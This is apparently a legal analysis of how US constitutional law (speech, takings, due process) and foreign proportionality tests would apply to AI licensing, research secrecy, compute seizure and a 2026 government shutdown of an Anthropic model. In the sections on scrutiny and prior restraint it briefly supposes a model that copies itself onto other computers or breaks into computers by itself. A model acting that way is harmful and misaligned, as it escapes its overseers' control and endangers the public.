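*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that First Amendment protection for code may be weak. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate through source code and even object code, the version a computer runs. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than any information it conveyed to readers.

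In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for 3D-printing guns, Judge Krause (2026) read the First Amendment's protection of code more narrowly than the court in *Junger* did. She held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming its protection must show how a particular use of the code expresses ideas. She compared this to bank robbery, which is not speech even if robbing a bank may be an instructive way to teach it. The publisher lost because its complaint never explained what its files did or communicated. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to settle when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

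Model weights look more like object code than source code. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine. Mark and Scher (2025) agree in *Governing AI R&D*, reasoning that nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. The *Bernstein* court expressly took no position on whether the First Amendment protects object code, so Mark and Scher overstate the opinion when they say the court declined to protect it.

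A publisher's best reply is that researchers release weights so others can examine a model, modify it and check published results. Under Krause's approach, this argument might be enough for a university that posts a small model alongside a paper. A company that posts weights mainly so customers can run them would have more difficulty.

### Training a model

Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution setting out the values it should have. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that this training is itself expression. He draws on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would carry a message. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a platform's selection of posts as editorial judgment. Barthold (2026), in *AI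 + 1A*, applies the same idea to a developer's choice of training data, alignment aims and guardrails.

These arguments would be strong against a rule telling developers which values to train into a model. They are much weaker against a ban on unlicensed training above a set amount of computing power, which applies regardless of the data or values used. A developer could still train a smaller model on the same constitution without a license.

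Government lawyers would cite *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, published by the free speech group FIRE, sets out the test. The government may regulate conduct that carries a message if it has the power to do so, its interest is important and unrelated to suppressing expression, and it restricts speech no more than that interest requires. FIRE notes that O'Brien was punished for destroying the card, not for his opinion of the war.

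The developer could cite a 1983 case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, to show that a state can burden speech by burdening the materials that produce it. But that tax applied only to the press, while a computing threshold would also cover models meant for writing software or designing proteins. If the First Amendment applies to a licensing ban at all, a court would probably treat the burden on speech as a side effect.

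The closest ruling on the regulation of training concerns only disclosure. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported in March that a court had found that California's law requiring developers to describe their training data was likely valid. The court treated the required descriptions as commercial speech, which gets weaker protection, and did not have to decide whether training is expression.

### Publishing research

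A paper describing a better training method is clearly speech, and banning it would ban the communication of an idea. The best argument against giving all such papers full protection is that some work as instructions. If a published method lets anyone build a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips otherwise needed, suppressing the method may do more to prevent such models than controlling the chips would.

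FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes a 1991 opinion in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. The court wanted to protect the free exchange of ideas. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it considered more like a compass. A research paper resembles the encyclopedia because a reader has to understand it before acting on it, while ready-to-run code attached to the paper is closer to the charts.

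Mark and Scher suggest that research in a commercial setting might get less protection than academic work. That seems doubtful for scientific papers, because the weaker protection for commercial speech mainly concerns advertising, and a paper is not an advertisement just because a company pays its author.

### The answers a model gives

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protects "speech, not speakers". In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Mintz (2025), she thought the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive those words, according to the Free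 Speech Center. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

Users' right to receive information is the better basis for challenging a shutdown order. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans write to the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the reader's right to receive the material, regardless of its foreign senders' rights. On that reasoning, users could challenge a shutdown order even if the model has no rights, and a court would not have to decide whether its developer "said" anything.

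The contrary argument is that speech requires someone who means to communicate. Mark and Scher give the example of a falling tree, which a person may hear without the crash being speech. No one at the developer chose the words of a particular answer, and the model may have no intentions. Mark and Scher find the intention in the user, who uses the model as a tool. This works well for someone drafting a speech but less well for someone asking a factual question, who does not know what the answer will be.

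Later rulings have not settled the matter. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on AI deepfakes in elections, as Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026) reports, but the challenger was a satirical news site and the speech was plainly human. In August another judge refused to block California's limits on addictive social media feeds for children. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he compared the feeds to a mirror of each user's interests, with no message from the platform. The case is only a loose comparison for chatbots, which compose their answers instead of passing on other people's posts. OpenAI's free speech defence is now being disputed in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Capriel's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (2026).

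Courts are unlikely to treat all AI output the same way. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at a privacy group, told a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that only some of what developers do to build these systems is expressive. The output also varies, since a model that explains how bank transfers work provides information, while an agent that sends the money is acting, even if it does so by producing text.

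### Content, function and the level of scrutiny

When a rule burdens speech, how strictly a court reviews it depends on what the rule targets. The Supreme Court restated the tests in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). A law that targets speech for its content gets strict scrutiny, and one that burdens protected speech only incidentally gets intermediate scrutiny. A law that restricts only unprotected speech, such as fraud or incitement, needs only a rational basis. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, because the state could keep the material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. For rules that mainly regulate conduct, the Congressional Research Service (2025) finds the standard less settled and sometimes close to rational basis.

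*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to judging a shutdown order. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users was unrelated to the content of the videos. The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate the feed, but the Court did not rely on that argument because it thought Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

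Much of this ruling would help a government defending an AI order. The Court accepted a prediction about what China might do, and it did not require the least restrictive measure. But it stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding. It was reviewing an act of Congress that followed years of failed negotiations with the company, and it gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. A letter from the commerce secretary would have a weaker claim to that deference.

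The reason for the order may matter even more. If officials shut down a model because it copies itself onto other computers, they are regulating what it does, and intermediate scrutiny would probably apply. If they shut it down because it persuades voters too well, they are objecting to its message. Shutting down a model because it explains how to grow a pathogen falls between the two, but is probably content-based, because the harm depends on what a reader learns. The government can win such cases, as it did over training for terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. *Paxton* is less encouraging for the government, because the majority said that strict scrutiny works as intended only if it is almost always "fatal in fact".

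One test in the TikTok opinion would have been difficult for the government in June 2026. The justices treated TikTok's inability to escape the law by changing what it published as a sign that the law was content-neutral. Anthropic, however, regained permission to offer Fable partly by adding a filter that made the model refuse more requests, which suggests that the government objected to the content of its answers. The government could reply, citing *Corley*, that it objected to exploit code because of what the code does when run.

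### Stopping speech in advance

Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state judge had shut down a scandal-mongering Minneapolis newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court lifted the ban by five votes to four. It held that the state could not ban future issues because of past ones, though people the paper had defamed could still sue. The Court mentioned a few possible exceptions, such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

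Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled for the newspaper by six votes to three, saying only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers now quote a test from the opinion of Justice Potter Stewart, who could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher present this test as the Court's standard, though only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion.

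The government has met that test once in a case about technical information. In March 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country build a bomb sooner. He blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly stopping the magazine would harm free speech, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to a nuclear war that would end everyone's rights.

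*United States v. Progressive* is a weak precedent because it is one trial judge's ruling, and the government dropped the case in September 1979 after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information. Judge Warren also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a judge asked to suppress a paper on AI training would have to accept forecasts about both the paper's consequences and the systems it might lead to. Warren reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could do far more harm than wrongly blocking it. That reasoning would apply to almost any claimed catastrophe, so a careful judge would want evidence for each forecast before relying on it.

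A developer could compare a shutdown order to *Near*, because the order would stop all of a model's future answers on account of a few past ones. The government would rather cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, not because of the books it sold. *Arcara* fits a model that breaks into computers by itself much better than one that gives bad advice.

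### A licence to train

Requiring a license for speech is a form of prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema manager showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked safeguards against censorship. Mark and Scher combine *Freedman* with related cases into four requirements: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

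A licensing ban might not need all the safeguards required by *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require them all for a park event permit system because officials did not consider what anyone would say. It still required adequate standards and effective court review. A ban based on computing power alone looks similarly neutral, but less so if developers can get a licence only by showing that their models will refuse certain questions.

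A computing threshold determines when a developer needs a licence, but not how to get one. A rule that officials may license any model they consider "safe" would let them favour friends. Published tests with fixed pass marks would be clearer and much easier to defend.

The 30-day limit in the voluntary framework of June 2026 suggests that officials could decide on a finished model by a deadline. Before training, however, there is no model to test, and officials would be judging plans. The law would also have to say what happens if they miss the deadline. Automatic approval could let a dangerous run begin, but *Freedman* forbids leaving the developer to wait indefinitely.

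A licensing scheme under the export control statute would start at a disadvantage in a First Amendment challenge, because Congress has barred APA review. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit found that the export licence rules for encryption gave officials too much discretion and lacked firm time limits and judicial review. That opinion, which the court later withdrew, is the closest a court has come to testing software licensing against *Freedman*.

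The burden of proof is the hardest requirement to meet. Most AI licensing proposals, including the one Mark and Scher describe, are meant to make developers demonstrate safety before they proceed, whereas *Freedman* required the censor to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. Mark and Scher say that approval regulation has sufficient safeguards built in, but they do not reconcile the burden it places on developers with *Freedman*. A 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas offers some help. The lead opinion excused the city from starting the lawsuit itself, partly because an owner whose whole business depends on a licence has a strong incentive to sue. An AI company that has already paid for its chips has a strong incentive to sue too.

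### Is it harder to classify research?

Mark and Scher compare licensing with a classification scheme, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let the government declare AI research secret. They conclude that classification would be harder to defend under the First Amendment. Licensing would be an administrative restraint that courts could uphold if its procedures were sound, whereas an order against publishing a paper would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test, and no AI disaster has yet provided the evidence that test requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the analysis, calls it a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise.

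Their ranking is right for a scientist with no government ties who wants to publish her own work. The government would be suppressing her paper because of its ideas, and no deadline or appeal procedure would cure that.

It is less clearly right for other researchers. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, and awarded the government his profits from a book he had published without doing so. Officials could ask for similar promises from researchers who want security clearances or access to government computers. Many companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, and would not sue for the right to publish them. The government could also prosecute leaks, which is not a prior restraint, though Mark and Scher point out that a trial may reveal more of the secret.

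Licensing may also be harder to defend than they suggest. They rely on courts treating safety tests as content-neutral, yet they accept that tests for dangerous biological knowledge would probably depend on content and trigger strict scrutiny. They answer that preventing biological weapons is a compelling aim and that carefully targeted tests could survive that scrutiny. This argument could justify refusing a licence to a model that had failed such a test, but it would be a weaker defence of a ban on starting to train, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to produce.

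## Seized computers, closed businesses and the right to a hearing

The Fifth Amendment gives a developer two more arguments, neither of which depends on whether a model counts as speech. The government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, a requirement that matters most when it seizes computers. It also may not deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to answer. This right to a hearing matters most when a shutdown order is aimed at one company.

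### Taking possession, forbidding use and destroying

In May 1943, with coal miners threatening a nationwide wartime strike, President Roosevelt told the interior secretary to take over the mines. Every mine had to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!", and mine officials had to agree to act as the government's agents. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), which FindLaw reproduces, all nine justices agreed that the seizure was a taking.

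The justices were more divided over compensation. Pewee had asked for its whole operating loss of about $36,000. The lower court awarded $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase paid under government control, and the Supreme Court upheld that figure by five votes to four. The dissenters would have awarded nothing, because the company had shown neither the mine's rental value nor any loss caused by the government. The owner of a seized data centre would need good evidence of its value.

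In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it had closed during World War II. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that their equipment and workers would move to copper and other metals the war effort needed. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop nearly everything else. The order lasted until June 1945, and the government estimated that losing the case might cost it $30 million to $60 million. The Court reasoned that officials had never occupied the mines or used the machinery, and had no need for the gold. The majority added that temporary limits on business are insignificant beside the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation.

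Harlan dissented in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co*, arguing that the order was a temporary taking and that the owners' right to payment should not depend on whether officials had planted a flag at the mine.

His objection applies to AI chips. A government that wanted a data centre to stand idle could post guards there and cut the power, or it could order the owner to switch the machines off. The owner would lose the use of the chips either way, but under *Pewee Coal* the government would probably have to pay for the guarded data centre, while under *Central Eureka* it might owe nothing for the order. Officials therefore have a financial reason to prohibit the use of property instead of seizing it, although *Central Eureka* would protect them less in peacetime because the majority relied so heavily on the war.

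The government can sometimes destroy property without paying for it. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, US Army engineers demolished the oil companies' terminals there. The government later paid for the fuel but not for the terminals, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held that it owed nothing for them. The terminals had become a potential weapon for the invader, and the Army had "destroyed, not appropriated" them, according to the opinion excerpted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*.

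Courts have also applied versions of this rule in peacetime. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court held that Virginia could order landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, and that the state did not have to pay for the trees. More recently, police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked a woman's house to reach an armed fugitive inside. The Fifth Circuit held in 2023 that she had no claim under the takings clause because the damage was necessary to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal the next year, but two justices called the question important and unsettled.

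An order to wipe a model that was already attacking a power grid would fit these cases well, but wiping a model because a later version might be dangerous would not, since no harm would be imminent.

### When a regulation becomes a taking

Most regulations leave owners in possession of their property but reduce what they can earn from it. Courts usually decide whether such a regulation is a taking by applying the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), and owners usually lose. In that case, the city had refused to let a railway company build an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, which still allowed the company to run its station. The Court considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what sort of government action it was. A physical invasion is more likely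 to count as a taking than a general programme that adjusts benefits and burdens across the community.

*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) is stricter. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots when the state banned building on them. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court said that a rule wiping out all economic use of land is a taking, whatever its purpose. The state does not have to pay, however, if the law of property or nuisance already forbade the use, because the owner never had a right to it. A nuisance is a use of property that unreasonably harms the neighbours or the public.

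*Lucas* may not help a company whose model officials have banned completely, because the case concerned land and the same opinion said that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless. The Court also refused in 2002 to apply *Lucas* to a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe, because the land would recover its value when the freeze ended. A shutdown order lasting a few months would therefore probably fall under *Penn Central*. An AI developer could reply that a frontier model, unlike land, soon becomes obsolete.

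### The pandemic cases

Courts are stricter with rules that force owners to let other people onto their property. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that gave union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the state had appropriated the farmers' right to keep people out, as Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case* explains.

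Landlords used this decision to challenge the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they said forced them to keep housing tenants who had stopped paying. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit ruled 2–1 that this could be a physical taking and sent the case back to the trial court. Judge Timothy Dyk warned in dissent that the "specter of takings liability" would change how agencies act, according to Law360.

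The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view of a local eviction ban in Los Angeles, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on 30 June 2025 (Mealey's, *Supreme Court Won't Rule On Whether COVID Eviction Ban Was 5th Amendment*, 2025). In March 2026 it also declined to hear a water-rights dispute over the line between physical and regulatory takings (Fed Circuit Blog, *United Water Conservation District v. United States*). The disagreement would matter little in a case about a federal AI order, because claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 go to a specialist court in Washington whose decisions the Federal Circuit reviews. *Darby* would therefore be the precedent.

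*Darby* also addressed whether the government must pay for an unlawful action, a question that would come up in almost any AI case. The Supreme Court had already said that the eviction ban almost certainly exceeded the health agency's powers. Government lawyers had spent months defending the ban as lawful, but now argued that the government owed nothing for it because it was unlawful. The Federal Circuit disagreed. The government can be liable for what an official does within his normal duties and in good faith, even if he misreads the statute, but not for what he does outside those duties or against an explicit prohibition from Congress.

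To win under ultra vires review, a developer has to show that an order violated a specific prohibition, such as the one protecting informational materials. That showing may get the order lifted, but it may also defeat the developer's claim for income lost while the order was in force.

The pandemic cases are less useful to companies that officials only ordered to stop operating. In early 2020 Dare County, on the North Carolina coast, kept non-resident owners away from their holiday homes for 45 days. The Fourth Circuit held in 2023 that this was not a taking, because the county had not occupied the houses or let anyone else use them, and the ban was short. A developer under a shutdown order is in much the same position, since nobody else is using its model.

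### Applying the tests

Seizing computers would probably be a taking, because the government would be in possession of them, as it was of the mine in *Pewee Coal*. The government must pay for goods it takes as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that raisin growers were entitled to payment when a federal programme made them hand over part of their crop. If the seized machines held a model's weights and officials copied and used those weights, the owner could claim separately, because the Court has treated trade secrets as property since a 1984 case about pesticide data.

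Barnett's proposal to move all large clusters into monitored data centres is a closer case. Owners who chose the building and kept control of their chips would have a weak claim. If officials controlled access and decided who could run what, the arrangement would look like government possession.

A licensing ban is probably not a taking. Owners keep their chips and existing models, and the chips can still earn money from other work. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that by October 2026 even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. A company that had built a data centre purely for one enormous training run would have the best claim, especially if officials banned the run halfway through. Inspections would not make the ban a taking, because *Cedar Point* lets the government require access as a condition of a permit.

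The outcome for **a shutdown order**, such as the one issued in June 2026, is harder to predict under the *Penn Central* factors. Fable 5 was unavailable for about eighteen of the 84 days between its release and its successor's, or roughly a fifth of its time as the current version. That loss is real, but Anthropic's other models kept running, and courts have often upheld government actions that caused greater losses. On the company's expectations, it helps Anthropic that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the order. The government would point out that Anthropic itself wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models. But Anthropic had asked for that power to operate through a fair and transparent statutory process, and could argue that it never expected an order by letter.

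The government's purpose would probably decide whether it owes compensation. An order that prevents serious harm to the public resembles the cedar case, and if nuisance law already forbade running the model, the government would not have to pay under *Lucas* either. But under *Lucas*, officials cannot prove a nuisance merely by declaring one, and the fact that similar owners may continue the same use suggests that it was lawful. Anthropic's complaint that rival models could find the same software flaws would therefore be relevant here too.

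Customers have little prospect of compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, which ruined a customer's valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Legion could have sought compensation by arguing that its contract to use Fable 5 was property, but it would probably have lost for the same reason.

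### What 100,000 chips would cost

Suppose the government seizes 100,000 chips and holds them for 180 days, or 432 million chip-hours (100,000 × 180 × 24). At $2 per chip-hour, the owner would be due $864 million.

That rate is out of date. In *United States v. New River Collieries Co* (1923), the Supreme Court held that just compensation is the market price at the time and place of the taking, where one exists. A Russian report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), cites Silicon Data figures showing that Nvidia's H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August. The cloud company Nebius then raised its H100 price to $4.50 from 1 October, and its price for the newer B200 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

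| Chip and hourly rate | Compensation for 100,000 chips over 180 days |
|---|---|
| Original assumption, $2.00 | $864 million |
| H100, upper end of the August 2026 market range, $3.00 | $1.296 billion |
| H100, Nebius price from October 2026, $4.50 | $1.944 billion |
| B200, Nebius price from October 2026, $8.50 | $3.672 billion |

At the latest H100 price, the bill is $1.944 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The government would argue for less. Nebius's $4.50 price is for customers who rent on demand, and anyone renting 100,000 chips for six months would expect a large discount. A cloud price also covers electricity, cooling and staff, so the government would deduct whatever it paid for those itself.

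The owner would argue for more than the rent, because an interrupted training run can cost it far more, but the law limits compensation for such losses. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), a family whose land the Army had taken could not recover for the loss of the business they ran on it. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is more favourable to owners. The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Supreme Court said that the owner could claim for the customers it lost in that time. To rely on *Kimball*, a laboratory would want to show that the government had taken over its whole business, which it could hardly do if it had lost only one of its five data centres.

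### Why compensation seldom stops a measure

Under the takings clause, the government may take property if it pays. The Supreme Court repeated in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts have no reason to block a taking as long as the owner can sue for payment. A developer that wants its computers back therefore has to argue that the seizure was unlawful for a reason other than nonpayment. If the order was arbitrary, the usual remedy is an injunction, as the Court noted in *Central Eureka*.

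The steel companies got their injunction because Truman had no power to seize the mills, but they might have had trouble getting paid. The Federal Circuit points out that the *Youngstown* majority ruled on the seizure immediately partly because it doubted whether owners could recover for property that officials took unlawfully, and thought the damages would be hard to measure. *Darby* makes payment more likely, but if a president seized data centres after Congress had let the requisition power lapse, the owners might still be unsure of being paid.

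Payment is also slow. The gold miners' case ended sixteen years after the order that closed their mines. The landlords in *Darby* sued in 2021, and it was June 2025 before the Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to the U.S. government's request for more time to appeal (2025). The government then decided not to go to the Supreme Court, the California Apartment Association reports. By then the landlords had won only the right to continue their suit. A large cloud company could wait that long for its money, but a start-up might go bankrupt first.

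### Who gets a hearing

A company can demand due process only if the government is depriving it of something it already has, such as property or an established right, and not a benefit it merely hoped for. This makes a ban on unlicensed training runs fairly safe from due process challenges. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that Denver property owners had no right to individual hearings before a tax increase that applied to all of them, and a general rule about training runs is similar. Once the ban is in force, a company applying for its first licence is only hoping for a benefit, unless the law entitles anyone who passes the tests to a licence.

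Mark and Scher call the due process risks of AI licensing "negligible", but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The advice is sound because revoking a licence during a training run would take away something the company already had, so it would require a hearing.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the usual test for how much of a hearing someone gets, and when. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing in person beforehand. The Supreme Court held that a full hearing afterwards was enough, after weighing:

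- what the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the extra safeguard.

### Acting first and listening later

The government's interest is greatest when waiting would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten and demanded them for destruction. The owner wanted a hearing first. The Supreme Court said the city could destroy dangerous food immediately, and the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been good.

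*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a shutdown order because it involved a working business. A federal law required inspectors to halt a surface mine at once if they found an immediate danger to the public or a risk of significant, imminent environmental harm. The Court upheld the inspectors' power to do this without a prior hearing. It thought the statute's criteria were specific enough to limit mistakes, and the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

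An outside check on the facts also helps the government justify acting before a hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a regulator suspended a bank president without a hearing after a grand jury indicted him. The Court accepted that he could wait up to 90 days for a decision, partly because the indictment showed that the suspension was not baseless.

For a compute seizure, the government would also have to explain why it could not give a warning. In 1974 the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without notice, since someone could have sailed it away. In 1993 it required a hearing before the government seized a house in Hawaii, because a house cannot be moved. A data centre is also hard to move, but the model weights stored in it fit on a portable drive. A court might therefore let officials secure the weights immediately but require a hearing before they could keep the building.

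### What Ralls adds in a national security case

Ralls, a Chinese-owned firm, bought wind farm projects in Oregon without first asking the Committee on Foreign Investment to review the deal. The committee, a group of federal agencies that checks foreign purchases for security risks, reviewed it afterward. Ralls answered the committee's questions and gave it a presentation, but the committee never told the company what its security concerns were. In September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects within 90 days.

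The government argued that Ralls had taken a risk by not seeking approval and had already had its chance to speak. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in 2014. Ralls had property to lose because it owned the projects under state law from the day it bought them, and a company cannot rebut evidence it has never seen. The court applied *Mathews* and required notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and an opportunity to answer that evidence.

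An AI developer would rely on *Ralls* more than on any other due process case, because an important appeals court ruled unanimously against a president even though the judges refused to second-guess the threat he had identified. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic proper notice would also support the developer, though the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's due process claim in the related case. The main limit of *Ralls* is that it did not involve an emergency, since nobody claimed that the wind farms would do immediate harm.

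### Ninety minutes

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, from a source at Anthropic, that officials telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and gave it ninety minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. The company did not comply. The letter containing the order arrived more than four hours after the call, and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. A telephone demand has no legal force by itself, so a due process claim would have been about the letter, which took effect at once.

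The Harvard Law Review essay describes the letter as "issued without warning". Officials would dispute that, and one told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) describes several calls in which Dario Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Due process does not always require a formal hearing. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an informal talk was enough before a school suspended a pupil for a few days, as long as the school explained its evidence and let the pupil give his side.

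Anthropic gave its side but had little evidence to respond to. It obtained a report it believed was the basis for the order and showed it to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the contents. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the government had also run its own tests. There is no public sign that officials showed the company those results before sending the letter.

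Under *Mathews*, the company had a great deal to lose. Investors had recently valued it at more than $900 billion, and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The risk of a mistake was also considerable. The alarm came from other companies, and cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. An extra day with the technical evidence could have narrowed the dispute, and staff from both sides did meet three days later.

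The government would answer that a day is a long time to wait if criminals can already use a model to attack hospitals. A judge would probably accept this argument for the first night. She might be less receptive if she learned that Anthropic had notified officials several times about the planned release and they had not objected, as a source close to the company told Axios. But a danger can come to light after a product goes on sale, and *North American Cold Storage* does not require officials to have spotted it earlier.

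The government's conduct in the days that followed is harder to defend. The mining law in *Hodel* had written criteria and a five-day deadline for temporary relief, whereas Rozenshtein called Lutnick's open-ended letter "standardless". The letter did explain how to apply for a licence, and the government could present the application as the company's chance to be heard. But an applicant who does not know what the danger is can only guess what would satisfy the official, who had to presume against approval under the rule Lutnick cited. The talks that restored access would help the government's case, although officials could have ended them at any time.

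Legion would have had a weaker claim than Anthropic. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government had cut off funding to a nursing home, and the residents wanted a hearing before they had to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. An AI company's customers are in a similar position, except for any foreign nationals whom the order covers directly.

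A developer that won on due process might still not get its model back soon. The D.C. Circuit sent Ralls's case back so that the company could see the unclassified evidence and respond, but it did not return the wind farms. The two sides settled in 2015 without any court overturning the president's finding. An equivalent ruling for Anthropic would have given it a written summary of the government's tests and a meeting with someone who could lift the order.

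## Proportionality in Canadian, British and European courts

American courts apply separate tests to a developer's claims about speech, property and a fair hearing, while courts in Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe decide most claims about rights with a single test, proportionality. Under that test, the judge asks four questions in a fixed order, and the government loses if it fails any of them.

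### The four questions

In 1982, police in Ontario found David Oakes carrying eight small vials of hashish oil. The drug law then required anyone caught with a drug to prove that he was not a dealer. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down that rule because it violated the presumption of innocence, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects, and because possessing a small amount of a drug is poor evidence that someone sells it. The Charter allows "reasonable limits" on rights if the government can justify them, and the Court used the case to set out what a justification must contain. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* still describes this *Oakes* test as well established.

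The best-known British version comes from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury ordered every financial firm in Britain to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed gave the fullest account of the test in that case. He was dissenting, as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) points out, but later judges adopted his four questions:

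1. Proper aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Rational connection: does the measure help to achieve that aim?
3. Least intrusive means: could the government have used a milder measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Fair balance: does the harm to people's rights outweigh the importance of the aim, counting the aim only to the extent that the measure will advance it?

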